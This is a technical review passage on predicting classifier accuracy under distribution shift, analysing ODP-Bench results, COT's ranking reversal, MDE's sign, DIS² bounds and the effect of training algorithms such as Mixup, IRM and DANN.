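Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using PACS, which has seven categories and no strong spurious correlation. They measured rank correlation for the five predictors that do not need a variety of classes, using one category at a time so that each target again had a single class. The second column below gives the average over the seven categories.

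| Rank correlation | PACS, all categories | PACS, one category | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| DoC | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 | −0.75 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.79 |
| MaNo | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.47 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| COT | 0.50 | not tested | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |
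| COTT | 0.64 | not tested | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |

Restricting PACS to a single class did not hurt these five predictors. Their average correlation was 0.73 on single classes and 0.72 on the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. They suggest that a model trained on CelebA associates blond hair with women and so labels blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

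Any predictor that uses confidence as a sign of accuracy can misjudge such a model. Suppose one model recognises 10% of blond men and has an average confidence of 0.9, because it assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions. Another has learned the association less strongly, recognises 45% and has an average confidence of 0.6. Ranking the two by average confidence would put the first model higher, even though the second is more accurate.

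The PACS test is inconclusive. The subpopulation datasets have two classes, and on Waterbirds and CelebA the target data belong to the class that was rarer in training. A model can be biased against a rare class without any spurious correlation, and PACS, which has seven categories, is a poor test of that bias.

CheXpert is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds and CelebA as having spurious correlations, but list only attribute and class imbalances for CheXpert. Yet CheXpert has the lowest average in the benchmark, and four of the five predictors ranked its models in roughly the reverse order.

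### Why COT reverses the order

The PACS test did not include COT and COTT, so their results need a separate explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the two methods' assumption that class frequencies change little. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* argues that this holds for most natural shifts.

COT's quotas are enough to produce the reversal. About 15% of the people in CelebA's labelled data are blond, so COT assigns 15% of the target images to "blond" and 85% to "not blond". Suppose every model assigns probability 1 to its predicted class. Because every man in the target is blond, a model's accuracy is the share of them it classifies as blond.

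| Share of blond men called blond (true accuracy) | Share COT has to reassign | Accuracy estimated by COT |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 45% | 55% |
| 100% | 85% | 15% |

Above 15%, the estimate falls by one point for every point that true accuracy rises, so the rank correlation is −1. This calculation involves no spurious correlation. The same models would get the same estimates if the target contained only blond people, of both sexes. Real models are less certain, but the correlations of −0.922 on CelebA and −0.960 on Waterbirds are close to what the quotas alone would produce.

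The single class probably affects the nuclear norm too, but it can help this predictor, because the score rises as predictions become more varied. If models recognise fewer than half of the blond men, a better model gives more varied predictions and gets a higher score. Above half, greater accuracy makes the predictions less varied and lowers the score. Nuclear norm and dispersion were the only predictors with correlations above 0.3 on all three datasets, but the nuclear norm's result may depend on the models being poor.

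The exact values are less reliable than the pattern. Each subpopulation dataset has 30 models, made up of five random seeds for each of six combinations of architecture and pretrained weights. If models from the same combination had similar accuracies, a score that ranked the six combinations correctly but ordered the models within each at random would reach an average correlation of 0.97. Most of the 30 models may therefore add little independent evidence, so a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

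### What the benchmark leaves untested

To choose between the assumptions in the earlier sections, a user needs to know whether p(y|x) or p(x|y) stays fixed, and ODP-Bench's shift labels do not provide this. ODP-Bench labels both Waterbirds and NICO++ as changes of background. Both could count as covariate shift, because a person would give a bird or a bicycle the same label in any surroundings. But nine predictors were effective on one dataset and only one predictor was effective on the other.

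None of the ten predictors was built for label shift or sparse shifts. The benchmark leaves out methods that require training additional models, but that rule would not exclude BBSE or LEAP, because neither requires this. The ordinary label-shift assumption would not hold on Waterbirds anyway, because the backgrounds change within each class.

Sparse joint shift is a better match, because only the label and the background shift if each group's distribution is fixed, as in Yang and colleagues' definition. A user who knows the backgrounds could apply BBSE to the land scenes alone. Suppose that, among labelled images with land backgrounds, a classifier predicts "waterbird" for 60% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. If it also predicts "waterbird" for 60% of the target images, then (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 100% of them are waterbirds, and its accuracy is 60%.

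The difficulty would be finding enough labelled examples. Waterbirds' validation set is unusually helpful because each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Its 1,199 images include 133 waterbirds on land, enough to measure a 60% recognition rate with a standard error of about 4 points. A validation set with the same proportions as the training data would have about 14, and the standard error would be 13 points.

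## Models not trained by empirical risk minimisation

Most of the models in the tests described so far were trained with ERM. An accuracy predictor that works on these models could do better or worse on models trained with generalisation algorithms, which are designed to keep accuracy high under distribution shift.

### Why ERM became the default

According to Yu and colleagues, no generalisation algorithm has significantly outperformed empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in experiments. ERM models are also easier to obtain, because researchers can download many finished ones for ImageNet, while testing predictors on another algorithm usually means training a new set of models. Several of the other algorithms also need training data divided into domains, such as photographs and paintings, and many datasets lack such divisions.

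Two training algorithms can produce equally accurate models whose accuracy is not equally easy to predict. For example, if two models both classify 70% of target images correctly, but one has an average confidence of 0.75 and the other 0.9, average confidence (AC) overestimates accuracy by 5 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second.

### When the training method should matter

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM needs labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and among these solutions it chooses the one with the lowest average loss. For example, a network may learn to tell cows from camels by whether the background is pasture or desert. IRM should discard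 the background and keep the animal's shape, because only the shape has the same relationship to the label in every environment.

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in every environment, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has nothing to discard. With unlimited data, it then reaches the same solution as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the two methods need similar amounts of data to get close to that solution.

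If the background is instead related to the label through a common cause, or because the label affects the background, ERM continues to use the background however much data it has. IRM gets close to the solution that uses only the shape, given enough environments. The proof covers linear and polynomial models. In experiments with coloured digits, the two methods performed similarly under covariate shift, and IRM did much better in the three versions where the correlation had other causes.

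Research on performance prediction relies on assuming covariate shift and on testing models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and these two gaps are related. Where covariate shift holds and data are plentiful, ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should produce much the same model, so results from tests on ERM models should also apply to IRM models. The training method matters most where p(y|x) changes, which is also where most predictors are no longer justified.

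A simplified version of the digit experiment shows how large the effect can be. It has two equally common classes. A digit's shape indicates the right class for 75% of both source and target images. Its colour indicates the right class for 85% of source images but only 10% of target images, and errors in shape and colour are independent. The best model for the source follows the colour, with a confidence of 94% when the shape agrees and 65% when it does not. An invariant model follows the shape, with a confidence of 75%.

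| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy estimated by AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM model | 85% | 10% | 74% |
| Invariant model | 75% | 75% | 75% |

AC's estimate is off by 64 points for the ERM model and exact for the invariant one, although both models are calibrated on the source and face the same shift. Its estimates for the two models are almost equal, and the model that is worse on the target has the higher source accuracy.

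If a model uses only certain features, and the probability of each label given those features stays fixed, then importance weighting on those features gives the right accuracy, even if p(y|x) has changed for the full input. A generalisation algorithm that finds such features can therefore make accuracy easier to predict, but nobody can confirm from unlabelled target data that it has found them.

### What four algorithms change

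Yu and colleagues tested predictors on models trained with Mixup, CORAL, RSC and SWAD. Each of these training algorithms could plausibly disturb a signal that some predictors use.

Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and forms

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

If λ is 0.7, a blend of a cat image and a dog image is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. The model learns to give less extreme probabilities, which may also lower its confidence on ordinary images. AC could then underestimate the model's accuracy. ATC could give a better estimate, because it sets its threshold using the same model's confidence on source data.

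CORAL, short for correlation alignment, acts on the features, the numbers that a network computes just before its logits. It adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between domains in how the features vary together:

penalty = ‖C_a − C_b‖² / (4d²),

where C_a and C_b are the covariance matrices of the features in two domains, d is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A low penalty makes paintings and photographs look alike to the final layer. The dispersion score depends on the same features, so it could change for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

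Representation self-challenging (RSC) finds the features that most strongly support the correct class for a training image, sets them to zero, and makes the network classify the image with the rest. The network learns several cues for each class instead of depending on one. Cropping a target image might then change the network's predictions less often, which would raise its neighbourhood invariance even if the remaining cues were misleading.

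SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a solution in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Averaging also removes some of the randomness that makes two training runs differ, so agreement between runs could overestimate accuracy.

These are only hypotheses about estimated accuracy. If an algorithm changes a signal by the same amount in every model, the models keep the same order and the rank correlation does not change.

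### The test on PACS

The test used PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlations separately for the models trained with each algorithm.

| Rank correlation | ERM | RSC | Mixup | SWAD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.784 | 0.698 | 0.740 |
| DoC | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
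| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.825 | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.740 |
| MaNo | 0.489 | 0.788 | 0.610 | 0.589 | 0.460 |
| Dispersion | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| MDE | −0.736 | −0.716 | −0.687 | −0.631 | −0.619 |
| Agreement | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| COT | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.804 | 0.605 | 0.599 |
| COTT | 0.636 | 0.785 | 0.831 | 0.704 | 0.770 |
| Average, as reported | 0.553 | 0.595 | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
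| Average with MDE's sign reversed | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| Average without MDE | 0.696 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

All four algorithms have a higher reported average than ERM. Yu and colleagues conclude that predictors can do better on models trained with generalisation algorithms. They suggest that these algorithms narrow the gap between source and target performance, which might make prediction easier. The comparison lists no accuracies, so readers cannot check whether the gap narrowed.

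Much of the apparent gain comes from the energy score MDE, whose correlation is negative for every algorithm. When this correlation moves closer to zero, the average rises even though MDE has become less informative. This accounts for about two-thirds of the reported gain for both SWAD and CORAL. With MDE's sign reversed, both fall slightly below ERM, and without MDE they are about 0.006 above it. RSC and Mixup keep gains of roughly 0.04 and 0.06 in both cases.

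A few predictors account for most of these remaining gains. With MDE's sign reversed, MaNo accounts for 78% of the net gain for RSC, and COT and COTT together account for 88% of the net gain for Mixup. Five of the ten predictors improved under RSC and five under Mixup, compared with three under SWAD and four under CORAL.

Agreement was the best predictor for every algorithm, but both agreement and neighbourhood invariance had lower correlations for all four algorithms than for ERM. Someone who runs only the best predictor would therefore rank models from these four algorithms slightly less accurately than they would rank ERM models, although the averages suggest the opposite.

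The results give the hypotheses little support. ATC and DoC ranked Mixup models slightly more accurately than ERM models, so softer confidence did no visible harm among the Mixup models. Agreement fell about as much for Mixup as for SWAD, and the dispersion score fell more for SWAD than for CORAL, so neither drop was specific to the algorithm named in the hypothesis.

Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the paper gives no error bars. If each correlation came from 30 independent models and the table averaged over the four styles, the standard error would be about 0.05 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 0.07 for the difference between two algorithms. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because models that start from the same pretrained weights are not independent. By these estimates, MaNo's rise under RSC and COT's rise under Mixup, both about 0.3, are too large to attribute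 to chance.

The range of accuracies in a pool of models also affects the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy. If one algorithm produces models with accuracies between 78% and 82%, and another between 60% and 90%, a predictor with errors of 3 points will rank the second group much better, even though it estimates accuracy equally well for both.

### Which sign is right for the energy score

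Whether to reverse MDE's sign depends on what the score measures. For logits f_k(x), the energy of an input is Z(x) = −log Σ exp f_k(x), so inputs with large logits have low energy. Peng and colleagues define MDE as the average of −log[exp Z(xᵢ)/Σ exp Z(xⱼ)] over the n target inputs. This simplifies to

MDE = log Σ exp Z(xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ Z(xⱼ).

Two inputs with energies of −10 each give an MDE of 0.69, while two with energies of −10 and −4 give 3.00. Adding the same number to every energy doesn't change the MDE, so for a fixed number of inputs it depends only on how much the energies differ.

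The paper is inconsistent about whether MDE rises or falls with accuracy. It describes a positive relationship and reports a correlation of 0.987 in one test. But its printed formula for accuracy counts the wrong predictions, so, read literally, MDE rises with error. Its theory also links MDE to the classification loss, which would make MDE fall as accuracy rises.

The proof does not settle the matter, because it compares MDE with the loss one input at a time, replacing a sum over all inputs with a single term. MDE is always zero for a single input, so the difference the proof calculates is just the negative of the loss and contains no information about MDE.

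The direction may also depend on what is being compared. Peng and colleagues follow one model across many datasets, whereas ODP-Bench compares many models on one dataset. Doubling a model's logits roughly doubles the differences between its energies but leaves every prediction the same, so equally accurate models can have different scores because their logits differ in scale.

So the negative sign in ODP-Bench is more than a convention. Reversing it is reasonable when comparing algorithms on PACS, where the correlation was negative for all five. But the direction of the correlation differs between datasets, and a user with no target labels would have to know it in advance.

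### Choosing between models from different algorithms

A developer cannot use separate correlations for each algorithm to predict whether a Mixup model or an ERM model will do better on the target, as an example with four hypothetical models shows.

| Model | Target accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, model A | 75% | 0.80 |
| ERM, model A | 70% | 0.90 |
| Mixup, model B | 65% | 0.75 |
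| ERM, model B | 60% | 0.85 |

Average confidence correctly ranks the two models within each algorithm, Mixup and ERM, so the rank correlation is 1 for each. For all four models together it is 0, because both ERM models have higher confidence than both Mixup models. Calibrating each model on source data would remove this difference in confidence if it were the same on the target data. The PACS test does not include a correlation for a mixed pool of real models, which would show how often mixing algorithms lowers the correlation.

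Using PACS also limits the test, because the analysis by Ahuja and colleagues suggests that the training method should matter more on datasets with a strong spurious correlation, such as Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Pretraining

Training usually starts from weights learned on other data. Yu and colleagues used PACS to compare three kinds of pretraining: supervised pretraining, which uses labelled images; MoCo, which uses no labels and trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image; and CLIP, which trains a network to match images with captions.

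Yu and colleagues tested the four predictors that did best overall. For ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT, the correlation with accuracy was lowest with supervised pretraining, higher with MoCo and highest with CLIP, while agreement did best with supervised pretraining. They suggest that models pretrained without class labels are less overconfident and may be better calibrated, which would help predictors that use confidence. They also suggest that agreement matches accuracy more closely after supervised pretraining. They did not test either explanation in this comparison.

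The comparison covers two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with five random seeds each, so each kind of pretraining would have a pool of ten models. If one architecture is always more accurate, a score that only distinguishes the two architectures reaches an average correlation of 0.76. Differences in correlation between such small pools therefore mean little.

For most predictors except ATC, the correlation was lower for ViT-B/16 than for the smaller ResNet-50. Pretraining and architecture can thus affect predictors even when the training algorithm is ERM, so a comparison of training algorithms has to keep both the same.

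### Models adapted to the target

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested predictors on models from five training methods. Yu and colleagues cite this paper in ODP-Bench but state, not quite correctly, that earlier work had applied predictors only to ERM models.

One of the five was ERM with heavy alterations of the training images, such as blanking out a square. Mixup also alters the training images, so there is no sharp boundary between ERM and generalisation algorithms. The other four methods use unlabelled target data during training, unlike CORAL, Mixup, RSC and SWAD when trained only on source domains. BN-adapt recalculates the network's normalisation statistics on target images. FixMatch trains the network on its own confident predictions. DANN and CDAN are domain-adversarial methods, which penalise features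 that would let a second network tell source from target.

Rosenfeld and Garg also propose an upper limit on the target error, called DIS². They train another classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. The limit is

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling term.

Suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source images and 35% of target images. The limit on target error is then 40% plus the sampling term. This limit is valid if the model's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, which here is 30 points. For the smallest target set in the tests, which has 68 images, the sampling term is at least 18 points at a 99% confidence level.

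Domain-adversarial training undermines this condition. A critic can be used to tell source from target by guessing "target" when it disagrees with the model and "source" when it agrees. On an equal mixture of source and target data, the guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the disagreement rate on the target minus the rate on the source. If training makes the features so similar that no such guess is right more than 55% of the time, D cannot exceed 0.10. DIS² then adds at most 10 percentage points to the source error, before the sampling term, even if training has matched the target's cats with the source's dogs and the model is usually wrong on the target.

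The experiments covered 11 image benchmarks and pooled results for ERM, FixMatch and BN-adapt. The last two columns give the share of cases in which each method overestimated accuracy.

| | Average error in points, ERM, FixMatch and BN-adapt | Average error in points, DANN and CDAN | Accuracy overestimated, ERM, FixMatch and BN-adapt | Accuracy overestimated, DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
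| AC | 10.6 | 10.8 | 88% | 98% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 10.9 | 83% | 98% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 8.4 | 70% | 82% |
| COT | 6.9 | 8.1 | 74% | 82% |
| DIS², using logits | 15.0 | 9.4 | 1% | 25% |

The errors of ATC and COT were 1.7 and 1.2 points higher for the domain-adversarial models, and all four estimators overestimated accuracy more often. DIS² came closer to the true accuracy for these models, but it was no longer a reliable lower bound because it overestimated accuracy in a quarter of cases. When the critic used the full set of features instead of the logits, DIS² never overestimated accuracy, but its average error for DANN and CDAN rose to 19.2 points.

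This is evidence that the training method can affect a predictor, but it does not compare ERM alone with anything else. The domain-adversarial models may also have had different target accuracies, which matters because Rosenfeld and Garg found that the estimators overestimated accuracy more as the true error grew. *ODD* (2025), a later extension of their method, accounts for the region where source and target overlap. Domain-adversarial training increases the overlap between their features whether or not the classes match, so such an extension would need testing on these models too.

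Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. TENT, a common method, updates some of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions on new inputs, which makes the predictions more confident. If a model's accuracy stays at 56% while its average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the error of AC grows from 14 to 34 points. Resetting ATC's threshold on source data would not necessarily fix the problem, because the adaptation raises confidence on the target inputs in particular.

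Test-time adaptation may fail to raise accuracy. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ODS*, note that most adaptation methods address covariate shift and ignore changes in class frequencies. They tested several on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, making one or more classes ten times as common as the others. Average accuracy was 55.8% without adaptation and 56.2% with TENT. Recalculating the normalisation statistics alone gave 60.7%. They measured accuracy, not the errors of performance predictors, so the effect on AC remains a hypothesis. An adapting model also keeps changing, so an accuracy estimate may not hold for later versions of it.

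### A test that would settle the question

A good test would vary the training algorithm and hold everything else fixed.

1. Train models with ERM, Mixup, CORAL, RSC, SWAD and IRM on the same source data. Use the same architectures, pretrained weights and number of random seeds for each.
2. Create targets with a known kind of shift from one labelled dataset. One set should have covariate shift, another label shift and a third a changed spurious correlation. Then add natural shifts.
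3. Fix each predictor's direction, threshold and calibration before looking at any target labels. Include source accuracy as a baseline.
4. For predictors that estimate accuracy, record the error in percentage points and whether it is too high or too low. For all predictors, calculate the rank correlation within each algorithm and for a mixed pool.
5. Compare errors between models with similar true accuracy, so that an algorithm does not appear easier to predict merely because its models are better.

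Training methods that use target inputs, such as DANN and TENT, need a separate comparison because the accuracy predictor would use those inputs too.

The number of different shifts matters more than the number of seeds. Suppose the difference between a predictor's errors on Mixup and ERM models has a standard deviation of 5 points across shifts. With 30 shifts, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 2.6 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point with the same probability would take about 200 shifts.

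*CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2024) contains 180 test sets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Of these, 143 were collected through image searches by colour and style, and the other 37 were generated with a diffusion model. Sets from the same search engine resemble one another, so the collection provides less evidence than 180 independent shifts would.

Sun and colleagues use the collection for two tasks, predicting accuracy and comparing generalisation algorithms. Both were harder on sets that differed more from the training data. Generalisation algorithms consistently beat the baseline on nearby sets, but their advantage shrank on distant ones. ATC's average error across 40 classifiers was 4.6 points on images found by keyword and 9.9 points on cartoons. These figures come from a line fitted to the other 179 labelled sets, so a user without such sets cannot count on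 the same accuracy. Applying the accuracy predictors to the models from the generalisation task would combine the two experiments.

If the estimation errors were about the same for every training algorithm at equal model accuracy, users could apply the results for ERM models to models trained with other algorithms. If an algorithm shifted a predictor's estimates by a constant amount, labelled source data or a few labelled target examples might be enough to correct them. If the errors differed between algorithms only when a spurious correlation changed, users would need to know both how the model was trained and what kind of shift to expect.
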